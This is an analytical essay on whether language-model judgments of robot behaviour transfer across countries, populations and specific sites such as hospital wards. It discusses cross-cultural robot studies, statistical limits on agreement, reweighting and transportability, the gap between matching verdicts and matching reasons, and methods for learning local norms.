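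Telling the models which country they were in didn't improve the score, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to −0.079. The only prompt that clearly helped gave examples of what people in that country tend to prefer, and it raised the score to 0.319. The researchers had written those examples to fit the Moral Machine scores, so the prompt contained hints about the answers. They argue that hints alone can't explain the result because the gains were uneven. GPT-4o didn't improve, and on choices between many and few people, the share of answers that followed the country order fell from 46% to 25%. But uneven gains show only that models don't always use hints, so hints could still explain the improvement.

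### Can car crashes set the standard for care robots?

The stakes are higher in the Moral Machine, where the people who lose out die, than in the robot scenarios, where they might have a bad night or wait a day for a train. Someone might spare a child in a crash because the child has more years left to live, but this reason doesn't apply when nobody's life is at risk. A care robot may also have duties to its patients that a car doesn't have to pedestrians. The Moral Machine answers date from 2016 and 2017, before most people had used a language model or encountered a robot in public.

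Ng and Kasneci recognise this danger and call it the "portability trap". They reply that car crashes and robot care both involve deciding who comes first when there isn't enough help for everyone. They compare only the order of the countries, so their method would still work if people everywhere cared less about age when no one's life was at stake. They describe the scores as a record of people's tendencies, not as a moral target, and concede that they can't verify whether the order stays the same when the stakes are lower.

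The reply works if lower stakes weaken every country's preference in the same way. It doesn't work if people in different countries have different reasons. In this invented example, positive numbers favour the young and negative numbers favour the old:

| Country (all numbers invented) | Concern for years of life | Respect for elders | Preference in a crash | Preference when nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
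| A | +6 | −2 | +4 | −2 |
| B | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |

People in country A favour the young more strongly than people in country B do in a fatal crash, but less strongly when nobody dies, even though their values have not changed.

People's preferences may also vary by setting. In Chinese, the models mostly favoured the child over the grandparent in the care scenario, but favoured an older adult over a younger one for an appointment to claim welfare. If Chinese people made the same distinction, China's single Moral Machine score for age couldn't reflect it.

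The study shows that the models' decisions don't follow the Moral Machine results, but it doesn't show whether they conflict with what people want from a care robot. Researchers could find out by asking people in the four countries about the nine scenarios.

### How Americans and Japanese judge a robot

There is some direct evidence on whether differences between countries carry over from one kind of agent to another. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, asked people about a runaway train in a mine. A repair worker or a repair robot can save four miners by taking an action that kills another one. Each participant read about either the human or the robot, then said whether it would be morally permissible to act. In the second of two experiments, the answers were:

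| Who could act | Permissible, Japan | Permissible, United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 39.7% | 56.8% | 17.1 points |
| Robot | 50.6% | 54.8% | 4.2 points |

The two countries differed four times as much about humans as about robots. This is a reason to be careful about applying the 90-society results, or those of the Moral Machine, to robots.

The samples weren't equivalent, however. The Japanese participants were students averaging 21 years old, while the Americans were MTurk workers averaging 37. The first experiment addresses this problem only for the Japanese sample, since its 503 Japanese participants came from a crowdsourcing website and averaged 46. They also found action more permissible for a robot (64.7%) than for a human (54.8%), in a slightly different version of the story. So the gap of about 10 points between robots and humans in Japan doesn't seem to depend on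 using students.

The American result is less certain. In an earlier American study of the first version, 73.5% found action permissible for a robot and 65.4% for a human. With only 127 participants, we estimate that this 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points. Americans may judge robots and humans alike, or they may judge them differently in the same way the Japanese do.

The percentages also leave out people who rejected the idea of judging a robot, for example because it was "just a robot". In the second experiment, this excluded 25% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese who read about the robot. The reference sample therefore consists of people who were willing to treat a robot as a moral agent. The Japanese were also more likely than the Americans to imagine two of the more machine-like robots.

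Blame varied less between the countries than these judgments of what is permissible. In both samples, people blamed a robot more than a human for failing to act, though the difference wasn't significant in the American sample alone. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this because they expected blame to depend more on how people generally reason about causes and intentions. If they are right, results from one country may better predict how people elsewhere will react to a robot's mistakes than which rules they want it to follow.

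### Touch written for Chinese and Belgian readers

In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*, Ren and Belpaeme (2025) tested whether models can adapt a robot's behaviour to a culture. They prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to describe ways to express 12 emotions by touching someone's bare arm. Some prompts named a Chinese context, some a Belgian one, and some neither. For anger, the responses included a slap on the back of the hand for Belgians and a quick, firm drag down the arm for Chinese people.

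Thirty-six Chinese and 36 Belgian participants read the descriptions, guessed the emotion and said whether the touch was appropriate. Half of each group read descriptions for their own culture, and half read those for the other culture. People who read descriptions for their own culture recognised six of the 12 emotions more often than chance. Belgians recognised only one from the Chinese descriptions, and Chinese participants recognised two from the Belgian ones.

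Half of the descriptions had a robot touching a person, and the rest had a person touching a robot. The results for a robot touching a person were:

| Participants | Culture named in the prompt | Appropriate | Inappropriate | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | 52.5% | 29.3% | 18.2% |
| Chinese | Belgian | 39.2% | 34.6% | 26.2% |
| Belgian | Belgian | 40.4% | 29.3% | 30.2% |
| Belgian | Chinese | 44.4% | 39.5% | 16.0% |

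Both groups rejected more of the touches written for the other culture, which suggests that the models adapted to some extent, since one group being stricter in general wouldn't produce this pattern. But Belgians also called more of the Chinese touches appropriate, because they were less often unsure about them.

Each row contains 324 answers from only nine people, who each judged 36 touches. One person who rejected everything could raise the share of "inappropriate" answers by up to 11 points, which is more than either of the differences in that column. Ren and Belpaeme's statistical tests treat all the answers as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

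It is also unclear whether naming a culture was better than naming none. Eighteen other participants, with no specified cultural background, read descriptions written without a culture in mind. They rejected 26.9% of the robot's touches, slightly fewer than either group did for its own culture, but the comparison is weak because these were different people. All the participants read about the touches in English and didn't see or feel them, so they might react differently if a robot actually touched them.

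### A nation is not a site

Even an accurate national average can be a poor guide to a particular place, because people within a country disagree so much. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Germans were slightly more willing than Japanese people to accept cleaning robots in their city, with averages of 5.74 and 5.44 on a seven-point scale. But answers varied more within each country than between them, with standard deviations of 1.52 in Germany and 1.25 in Japan. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen German would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries were the same.

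Two societies can also give similar average ratings for different reasons. Germans' acceptance depended directly on how useful and interesting they found the robot and how angry it made them, while trust, surprise and fear mattered more in Japan. These causes are tentative because the researchers inferred them from a single survey. Still, they suggest something the average ratings alone don't show, that a quieter, less alarming robot might win over more people in Japan than a more useful one.

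The kind of place can matter as much as the country. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) found relatively limited differences between caregivers' views in two cultural contexts. Participants from Mexico and Chile talked more about adapting robots to the circumstances and about relationships in care. But people in both contexts were often sceptical about robots in psychiatric and children's care, because patients there might not understand what the robot was and might be frightened. A national average for "hospitals" would not show that concern. In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, too, a change of situation usually affected people's ratings more than a change of society.

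Many workplaces also bring together people from several countries. *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (2025) reports interviews with organisations about customer-service robots in Dubai, which it describes as highly multicultural. No single country's norms would represent the customers at a service desk there.

Many hospital wards have staff and patients from more than one country. Suppose people in one country give a robot's behaviour an average rating of 7 out of 9, and people in another give it 3. If a ward in the first country has 60% of its staff and patients from the second and the rest from the first, its average would be 4.6 if everyone thought like their compatriots. A model that perfectly predicted the host country's average would overestimate the ward's by 2.4 points. Knowing both national averages would help only if the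 developer also knew how many people on the ward came from each country, and whether people who had moved abroad still judged things like those who had stayed.

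## What agreement with one population implies about another

Suppose a developer has measured how closely a robot's language model agrees with an online panel and wants to know how closely it would agree with the people on a hospital ward. The panel score alone isn't enough to tell, because the ward might agree with the panel about everything or about nothing. If the developer also knows how closely the panel and the ward agree, the two numbers together limit what the ward score could be.

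### Limits on a correlation

Call the model M, the population the developer has tested it on A, and the new population B. All three must have rated the same behaviours. The correlation between M and B then lies within

r(M, A) × r(A, B) ± √[(1 − r(M, A)²)(1 − r(A, B)²)].

The formula follows from treating each set of ratings as an arrow with one dimension per behaviour, whose coordinates are the ratings minus their average. The correlation between two sets of ratings is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If M is 20° from A and A is 30° from B, then M is at most 50° from B (when A lies between them) and at least 10° from B (when M and B are on the same side of A). The formula gives the cosines of these two extremes.

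GPT-4.5 accounted for 89% of the variation in the American panel's ratings of norms between humans, which means a correlation of √0.89 ≈ 0.943. If another population's ratings correlate with the panel's at 0.9, the model's correlation with that population is

0.943 × 0.9 ± √(0.11 × 0.19) = 0.849 ± 0.145,

or between about 0.70 and 0.99. At the lower end, the model would account for only half of the variation in the new population's ratings. If the two populations correlate at 0.7, the result is

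0.943 × 0.7 ± √(0.11 × 0.51) = 0.660 ± 0.237,

or between about 0.42 and 0.90.

The model's agreement with B is near the top of the possible range if its mistakes about A are in the same direction as B's differences from A. It is near the bottom if they are in the opposite direction, and in the middle if the mistakes are unrelated to those differences.

When the model matches A perfectly, the range of its possible correlations with B shrinks to a single point, r(A, B). So once a model is very close to the panel, further improvement on the panel can't raise its ward score above the level of agreement between the panel and the ward.

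### Limits on the mean absolute error

The limits for mean absolute error (MAE) are simpler. For any one behaviour, the gap between the model and B can't be larger than the gap between the model and A plus the gap between A and B. Averaging over all the behaviours gives

|MAE(A, B) − MAE(M, A)| ≤ MAE(M, B) ≤ MAE(A, B) + MAE(M, A).

The triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together, limits how much a model's error can differ between two populations. GPT-4.5's error for the American panel was 0.68 points. If another population's averages differ from the panel's by 0.5 points on average, the model's error for that population is between 0.18 and 1.18 points. If they differ by 2 points, its error is between 1.32 and 2.68, so the model must do badly there despite its good score on the panel.

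In the invented hospital example from the start, with its five behaviours, the panel and the ward correlate at 0.82 and differ by 1 point on average. Given the model's scores against the panel, its correlation with the ward has to be between 0.72 and 0.90, and its MAE between 0.8 and 1.2. The actual correlation is 0.76 and the actual MAE is 1.2. The MAE is at its upper limit because the model differs from the panel only in rating entry to a room whose door is ajar lower, and the ward rates that behaviour even higher than the panel does, so the error moves the model further from the ward.

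Both limits depend on how closely A and B agree, and to find that out, somebody has to ask people in B about the same behaviours. A developer who has those answers can score the model against B directly, so the limits are mainly useful when a published study reports how closely two populations agree but not the ratings themselves. Without any information about B, r(A, B) could be anything from −1 to 1, and so could the model's correlation with B.

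Guessing r(A, B) from surveys of norms between humans is risky, because two countries can disagree about what a human may do but agree about what a robot may do, as Komatsu and colleagues found for Japan and the United States.

### From one society or year to the next

GPT-4.5 beat every individual participant at matching Americans' average ratings, but such results vary widely between populations. Eriksson and colleagues compared other models with individual respondents in 90 societies. On average, GPT-5 was closer to a society's ratings than 55% of its respondents were, but the share ranged from 5% in one society to 94% in another. For Claude Opus 4.6, the average was 82% and the range was 17% to 99%. These shares also depend on how much respondents disagree, since a model beats more people where opinions are spread out. Even so, a model that beats most respondents in one society does not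 do so in every other.

A society can also become a different population over time. Twenty-six of the 90 societies had also been surveyed in 2000 to 2003, so Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right in 46% to 52% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65%. Assuming that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right in 56%. The two surveys questioned different people, so some of the measured change may not be real. Still, most of these models could not tell which norms had loosened, and a good score against old ratings is weak evidence about current ones.

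### Why a high score can hide every local difference

As the 90-society results showed, a model can score well in any one society just by reproducing the ranking of behaviours that all societies share. Suppose 90% of the variation in each population's ratings comes from the shared ranking and 10% from local differences. A model that reproduced the shared ranking perfectly but missed every local difference would account for 90% of the variation in every population, slightly more than GPT-4.5 did with Americans.

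Adding easy behaviours to a test makes this worse. In the hospital example, the model's MAE against the ward is 1.2. If the developer added ten behaviours to which the panel, the ward and the model all give the same rating, such as pushing a patient out of the way, the MAE would fall to 0.4, but the robot would be just as wrong about announcing its arrival.

### Scoring only the contested behaviours

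One remedy is to score the model separately on the behaviours about which the two populations disagree. In the hospital example, the panel and the ward agree about waiting behind a bed and about interrupting a nurse who is preparing medication. They disagree about the other three behaviours:

| Behaviours scored | Model's MAE against the panel | Model's MAE against the ward |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.2 | 1.2 |
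| The two on which panel and ward agree | 0 | 0 |
| The three on which they disagree | 0.33 | 2.0 |

On all three contested behaviours, the model's ratings are closer to the panel's than to the ward's. Using the panel's unadjusted ratings to predict the ward's would give an error of 1.67 on these behaviours, which is smaller than the model's error.

With data from many populations, researchers can remove what the populations' ratings have in common instead of choosing behaviours. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues subtracted the average across societies from each society's rating, and did the same with the model's predictions. They then correlated the remaining differences. If a model predicts the same ratings for every society, its remaining differences are all zero, however well it ranks the scenarios.

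When samples are small, a behaviour can look contested by chance. Suppose the panel and the ward have identical views, each average comes from 20 people, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of about 0.63. If the developer calls a behaviour contested when the averages are more than 1 point apart, about 11 in 100 behaviours will qualify even though the two groups agree on all of them. The model will seem to fail on these behaviours because the developer picked them for their unusual averages. The developer can avoid this by using half of the respondents to choose the behaviours and the other half to score the model.

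A score on contested behaviours shouldn't replace the overall score, because the behaviours everyone agrees about include some of the most dangerous mistakes a hospital robot could make. A developer needs to know that the model judges those correctly too.

### Reweighting the panel to match the ward

A developer who can't survey the ward may still know who is there, for example from the ages of its patients and staff. Survey researchers use such information to reweight a sample, a method they also call *poststratification*. They count a person's answers more heavily if people of that type are rarer in the sample than in the target population. For types of people z, such as age groups, the estimate for population B is

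Σ (over z) [average rating by people of type z in A] × [share of B who are of type z].

Whether this works depends on why the two populations differ. Here are two invented wards that both give announcing arrival aloud an average rating of 4, compared with the panel's 7:

| | Panel | Ward X | Ward Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share aged under 60 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Rating by people under 60 | 8 | 8 | 4.5 |
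| Rating by people aged 60 or over | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Actual average | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Estimate from the reweighted panel | | 4 | 7 |

Ward X differs from the panel only in its mix of people. Reweighting the panel's ratings to match that mix gives 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4, which is exactly the ward's rating. The developer could therefore find that the model's rating of 7 is 3 points too high without asking anyone on the ward.

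Ward Y has the same mix of ages as the panel, so reweighting by age changes nothing. But both age groups judge the announcement more harshly on the ward than on the panel, perhaps because the patients have just had surgery and sleep during the day. The developer would conclude that the panel needs no correction, when its result is off by 3 points for this ward. The same error can occur with education if graduates on the ward judge a robot differently from graduates on the panel.

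*Multilevel Regression and Poststratification in Psychological Research* calls the necessary assumption equivalence, meaning that after the adjustment, the people researchers didn't observe are like those they did. As *A causal inference framework for poststratification* points out, the sample doesn't have to be representative in every respect. But among people of the same type, being in the sample must be unrelated to the answer, and researchers can't check this condition with the data they have. In the hospital example, only ratings from the ward would show whether the ward is like X or Y.

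Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 40 panel members rated the announcement, and eight of them are 60 or over. To match ward X, those eight people's ratings must carry 80% of the weight. The estimate is then about as precise as a simple average of 12 people's ratings. If the panel includes nobody over 70, or nobody who has been a patient on such a ward, no weighting can represent their views.

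The characteristics that researchers usually record may not be useful for reweighting. In the study by Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, they had no significant link with the robot responses people preferred. If a characteristic doesn't affect people's judgments, reweighting by it barely changes the average. Any difference between the panel and the ward would then have to come from something else, such as the place.

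### What has to be the same in both places

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) describe this as a problem of *transportability*, which means determining when researchers can apply a causal effect from an experiment to a new population that they can only observe. A survey of norms is an experiment of this kind if researchers randomly assign scenarios to participants. The description of the robot's behaviour is the treatment and the rating is the outcome.

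In *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2016) answer the question with diagrams. Arrows show which variables influence others, and a marker points to each variable whose causes differ between the two populations. For ward X, the marker points only to age, and their method yields the reweighting formula above. For ward Y, it would point to the ratings themselves, and the developer could not recover the ward's average from the panel's answers.

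The diagrams also show when reweighting does harm. In one of Bareinboim and Pearl's examples, age affects the outcome, but researchers have measured only language skills, which depend on age. The two populations have the same ages and differ only in how language skills relate to age, so the original result applies without adjustment.

Here is a robot version with invented numbers. On both the panel and the ward, half of the people are under 60 and rate the announcement 7, and half are older and rate it 3, so both averages are 5. The developer doesn't know anyone's age, only who owns a smart speaker. On the panel, 80% of younger and 20% of older people own one, so owners give an average rating of 6.2 and everyone else 3.8. On the ward, only 40% of younger and 10% of older people own one, or 25% overall. Reweighting the panel by ownership gives

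0.25 × 6.2 + 0.75 × 3.8 = 4.4,

which is 0.6 points too low. The unadjusted panel was exactly right.

In another example, no amount of data from the first population is enough to draw conclusions about the second, because an unmeasured factor affects both the outcome and the characteristic on which the populations differ. Experience with robots could easily be such a characteristic. Panel members who have used robots may have sought them out because they like technology, while nurses have used one because the hospital bought it. If the developer reweights the panel by experience to estimate the nurses' ratings, the estimate will reflect the views of enthusiasts.

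Bareinboim and Pearl describe a procedure that takes any such diagram and either produces a correct formula or shows that none exists. But the developer has to draw the diagram, which requires knowing what the two populations have in common. Bareinboim and Pearl write that without such knowledge, nobody can justify applying results from one population to another.

*Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research*, drawing on Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath (2022), gives similar advice for comparing cultures. Researchers should first state how the populations differ and exactly what quantity they want to know for each one, then use a causal diagram to connect that quantity to what they can estimate from their samples. For a robot, the quantity might be the average rating that everyone who spends time on a ward in a given month would give a behaviour. "How appropriate people find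 it" is too vague, because it doesn't specify whether visitors count or whether the robot is working by day or at night.

Stating the target population also shows when a broader sample wouldn't help. In *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, Bulbulia (2024) supports sampling beyond Western societies but notes that researchers sometimes have to restrict the target population. His example is that a study of elderly care shouldn't recruit young children. A developer whose robot will work on one ward for older patients may learn more from 50 suitable people than from thousands around the world.

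### The same verdict for different reasons

Agreement can also fail to carry over because the model and the people gave the same answers for different reasons. Suppose people think a robot should be silent when patients are asleep, while a model's answers depend on whether it is night. If a test has patients asleep in every night scenario and awake in every day scenario, the model will agree with people every time. But on a ward where patients nap after lunch, a robot that follows the model's answers could wake them.

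Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, looked for such differences in moral judgments about human conduct. They chose 500 items from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral questions, and had three annotators from a pool of five judge each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items. For some types of question, the annotators and the models also picked their reasons from a list.

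The reasons matched much less well. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of reasons as the number of principles in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If one person picks harm and respect, and another picks harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3. They found these average overlaps:

| Type of question | Between two annotators | Between an annotator and a model | Between two of the three strongest models |
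|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action wrong? | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Is this a reasonable excuse? | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

The annotators barely agreed with each other about reasons, and a model's reasons overlapped with a person's only slightly less than another person's did. These figures therefore don't show a large difference between people and models. The models' reasons were much more alike, so asking several models would give a misleading impression of consensus.

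The reasons each group chose are better evidence. When annotators judged excuses, they most often said the excuse was irrelevant to the duty (38%), while the three strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. In one item, someone's excuse for not paying at a toll booth is that the car is stolen. Everyone rejected it, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, while all the models called it morally wrong. A model that responds to the theft instead of the duty to pay might accept an equally irrelevant excuse that involves no wrongdoing, although the study didn't test this.

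Agreement on verdicts is also weak evidence that the reasons match. Claude and Gemini agreed with the majority almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from the annotators' than Claude's was. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. All five annotators had a broadly Central European background, so the study can't show whether people elsewhere would give the models' reasons more often.

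### Robots that refuse an instruction

*GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection* (Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek, 2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts and reasons with people's. It used eight scenarios in which someone asks a robot to violate a norm, such as by giving a student the answer during an exam. GPT-4 ranked five replies: agreeing, refusing without a reason, and refusing with a reason based on the situation, on the robot's role, or on both. One hundred people on Prolific, 12 or 13 per scenario, said whether the robot should comply and which kind of reason mattered most. They then rated the reply GPT-4 had ranked first.

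GPT-4 ranked a refusal first in all eight scenarios, and 81 of the 100 participants agreed that the robot should refuse. Some of the others thought a robot should obey a person no matter the request. But the study included no acceptable requests, so a model that refused everything would have done just as well.

Sixty-four participants chose a different reason from GPT-4's, but that figure alone doesn't show that GPT-4's reasons were unusual, because the participants also disagreed with each other. Forty-four said the role and the situation were equally important, 33 chose the situation and 23 chose the role. If we ignore differences between the scenarios, two participants picked at random would give the same answer about 36% of the time (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.23²), and GPT-4 also matched 36% of participants. People facing the same scenario probably agreed with each other more often than that.

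Eighty participants rated GPT-4's reply appropriate or highly appropriate. People who agreed that the robot should refuse gave higher ratings (4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.37), but choosing the same reason as the robot made no clear difference. Wen and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate any relevant reason, or that the robot's reply may have persuaded them. Either way, people's ratings of whether a robot's reply is appropriate are a poor measure of whether they share its reasons.

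The reasons matter more for what the robot does next. In one scenario, a robot in a pharmacy has already dispensed a patient's medication when the pharmacist asks for help dispensing it. The robot could refuse because the patient already has the medication, or because a good teammate doesn't help another teammate dispense medication. Both reasons lead to the right answer here, but when the next patient arrives, a robot that acted on the first would help and one that acted on the second would refuse again.

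GPT-4 ranked the first of these replies highest and the second lowest, so in this case its top choice was the reason that would carry over. In the scenario where someone asks the robot to change an absent teammate's peer evaluation, GPT-4 ranked the reply "because Mark is not here" fourth, which seems sensible, since the change would be no better with Mark in the room. Wen and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on language models to reason about why an action is inappropriate. Their results support caution, but they didn't test whether GPT-4's verdicts would change correctly when the circumstances did. Researchers could test this by writing two versions of each scenario, for example with the medication dispensed in only one, and giving both to the model and to people at the site.

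## People at the place where the robot works

People at the deployment site know things about it that respondents on an online panel don't, however carefully the developer words the question. Staff on a hospital ward, for example, know which corridor has to stay clear and which patients sleep after lunch. People at the site also have to put up with the robot. These are good reasons to use them as the reference sample, but there are usually few of them, and many have never had to think about how a robot should behave.

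### One robot in two kinds of hospital unit

Some of the clearest evidence that sites differ comes from a single hospital. For their ethnographic study *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) spent time among staff to learn how they responded to TUG, a robot that drives itself through the corridors to deliver medication. They compared medical units with post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth.

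Staff in the post-partum units fitted the robot into their work, while staff in the medical units resisted it. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a review of 47 publications, reports that obstetrics nurses described their relationship with the robot as friendly, whereas some internal medicine staff attacked it physically and verbally.

Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the difference to the patients, whose needs shaped the work in each unit. Staff in the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot took more effort than it saved. Their corridors were busy and cluttered, so the robot often broke down or bumped into people.

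The robot's announcements particularly irritated staff. In *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a reposted *New Scientist* report on the research, a nurse recalls swearing at the robot for announcing its arrival during a phone call. The report also quotes a complaint that staff step aside for patients but the robot drives straight on. Staff in both kinds of unit disliked the robot stopping in a corridor for several minutes, because it could be in the way in an emergency.

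It would be easy to conclude that the units had different norms. But the study is about how staff received the robot, which depends on workload and benefits as well as norms, and the units could have had the same norm under different conditions. Suppose staff everywhere rate a spoken announcement 8 out of 9 when the nurse is free and 2 when the nurse is busy. If nurses are free 80% of the time in one unit and 30% in another, the average ratings are

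0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 and 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8.

In that case, a robot that knew the general norm and could tell whether a nurse was busy would behave well in both units, and the developer wouldn't need local ratings. Researchers could test this by giving people in both units the same detailed scenario, such as one where the nurse is on the phone and a patient is asleep nearby. If the ratings still differed, the units would have different norms. If the ratings matched, the developer would need facts about each unit more than opinions from it, though the staff may be the only people who know which facts matter.

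### What an outsider wouldn't know

Outsiders cannot work out some local rules from general knowledge. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, studied a hospital basement in Denmark where robots pulled heavy carts of cutlery. The narrow corridors had one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for heavy traffic, such as the porters' trucks. A panel member in another country could hardly guess that people cycle there or which lane a robot should use.

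The staff didn't know either, because the hospital had never assigned the robots a lane. It later marked robot lanes at the junctions, but the robots often left them to avoid people and objects, and drove down the middle of the corridor, where staff couldn't pass them.

Other hospitals have their own problems. Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels* (2021) describes delivery robots at St. Olavs hospital that annoy staff by taking the lifts. In *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction With a Socially Assistive Robot in Pediatric Health Care*, staff at a children's clinic valued a robot mainly for helping families find rooms, because the building had four-digit room numbers that kept changing. Someone who had never been lost there might well rate a robot's offer of directions as unnecessary.

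People on streets adapt to robots in ways that a written scenario would probably leave out. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, recorded about 12 hours of video around delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. In one scene, a restaurant worker unloading food pulls a trolley out of a robot's way and waits until it has passed before putting down a traffic cone. In another, a window cleaner stops work to let a robot through, but the robot slows down instead of hurrying past as a person would. The cleaner tells it to hurry up and gives it a little kick.

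An online respondent who read that "a delivery robot passes a window cleaner" might rate this as perfectly appropriate, since the description omits that the cleaner has to stop working. The window cleaner might rate it lower.

Some of this knowledge extends beyond a single site. Pelikan and colleagues point out that British residents can tell from a row of wheelie bins that it is collection day and the bins will be gone soon, whereas scaffolding may stay for months. People from another British town would know this too, so a national sample would do for such questions. The lanes in the Danish basement, however, are a convention of one building.

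### Users, bystanders and buyers

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2020), in *The Forgotten in HRI*, argue that research has concentrated on users, who choose to interact with a robot, and neglected people who merely happen to be near one. They call these people *incidentally copresent persons*, or InCoPs.

A delivery robot on a street meets far more bystanders than users. The café worker who loaded the coffee sees the robot only at the start, and the customer who ordered it sees the robot only when it arrives. In between, the robot meets pedestrians, drivers and people at work. Pelikan and colleagues go further than Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues and object to calling these people "incidental", because they are there for their own reasons, as the window cleaner was, and their presence is incidental only from the designer's point of view.

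Visitors can have purposes that conflict with the robot's. Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025) make this point in *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* about a social robot they tried out in a church. A tourist there may welcome a robot that starts a conversation, while someone who came to pray may not.

Staff also differ among themselves. The Danish hospital installed its robots to spare the kitchen staff heavy work, but the porters, who used the same corridors, got only delays from them. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The kitchen staff then couldn't rely on the robots, and eight of the 16 whom Tornbjerg and Kanstrup interviewed did some of the robots' tasks themselves. Because 16 of the 26 people interviewed were kitchen staff, an average of all 26 would mostly reflect the group that the hospital meant to help.

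The person who buys a robot may never encounter it. MultiCare, a health system in Washington State, introduced 14 Moxi robots, which fetch supplies and laboratory samples, and had suspended the programme by 2025. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* reports that nurses found the robots annoying and in the way, while administrators said they didn't make financial sense. Only the nurses' complaint is about how the robots behaved.

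These people may also have different reference networks, so a site survey should record whether each person uses the robot, works around it, is a patient or visitor, or helped decide to buy it. How to settle disagreements between these groups is a separate problem.

### Ways to collect a site's norms

Watching people is the obvious way to start and doesn't take up their time, but it reveals some norms much better than others. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* explains that when everyone obeys a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see. An observer can also mistake a widespread preference, such as putting milk in coffee, for a norm.

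Observers can also misread reactions to a robot. Pedestrians in the English videos stepped aside, turned sideways or squeezed past lampposts to let the robots through. Pelikan and colleagues warn that making way for a robot doesn't imply accepting it. The window cleaner's kick could be misread the opposite way, as abuse, although in context it was closer to hurrying along a slow walker.

Researchers can reveal hidden prohibitions by breaking them on purpose, a method called a breaching experiment. *Incidental encounters with robots* (2022) used such experiments in a study of more than 300 outdoor encounters between robots and passers-by. The method suits a public square better than a hospital ward, where breaking a rule could hurt someone.

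Interviews can uncover the reasons behind behaviour. Without them, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup might have assumed that a robot standing in a locked room had broken down. But interviews produce descriptions rather than numbers that a developer can compare with a model's answers. Getting those numbers requires people at the site to rate specific behaviours, preferably ones that the observations and interviews have shown to matter there. For example, "The robot waits in the pedestrian lane while a porter's truck passes" would be a useful item in the Danish basement but meaningless almost anywhere else.

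People can also correct the robot while it works. Their corrections can cover situations that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, but the robot has to make the mistake first. The corrections also come only from people who are willing to speak up, which may leave out those whose corrections matter most, such as a nurse who is too busy to deal with the robot.

### A method for teaching norms

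Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, combine several of these approaches. Their system stores each norm as a link from a context C to an action A, with a force f between −1 (strictly forbidden) and 1 (strictly required):

N = C ↦ D_f(A),

where D marks the action as required, allowed or forbidden. For example, the system could link being in a patient's room to being quiet, with a force of 0.7. The method has four steps:

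1. Researchers define the community and the robot's role, then collect an initial set of norms. They ask people what one is supposed to do, or not allowed to do, in particular places. For a nursing robot, they would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people concerned.
2. Programmers put these norms into planning software that doesn't yet control a physical robot. The software looks for a plan that achieves the goal while violating norms as little as possible. Efficiency counts as one more norm, perhaps with a force of 0.3, so that the system can weigh speed against politeness.
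3. Human teachers play a "norm learning game" with the software. A teacher might tell it that it is at the front desk and has to deliver Ms Jones's medication. It proposes a series of actions, and the teacher corrects them.
4. The researchers repeat the process in virtual reality and then with a physical robot, which continues to learn after deployment.

The teacher in the third step can correct three kinds of mistake. The system may get the context wrong, for instance by treating a patient's room with a visitor in it like one without a visitor. It may lack a norm, such as a rule that the chief physician has to approve pain medication. Or it may give a norm the wrong force, for example by entering a room through an open door without first announcing itself. After such corrections, a general rule to be quiet can coexist with a more specific rule to speak when delivering medication.

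The method calls for teachers from the community where the robot will work, but nobody from such a community had yet taught the system. Malle and colleagues tested only the first step, on norms for humans. They showed 80 MTurk workers pictures of everyday places, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and gave them a minute per picture to type what people should do or were not allowed to do there. The paper reports no results from the learning game and describes a full test as future work.

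The answers depended strongly on the place. Of the 80 most frequently mentioned requirements (ten for each of eight places), 70 appeared for only one place, as did 37 of the 80 most frequently mentioned prohibitions. This supports asking about specific contexts, but each place in the study was of a different kind, so the results can't show whether norms differ between two libraries or two hospital wards.

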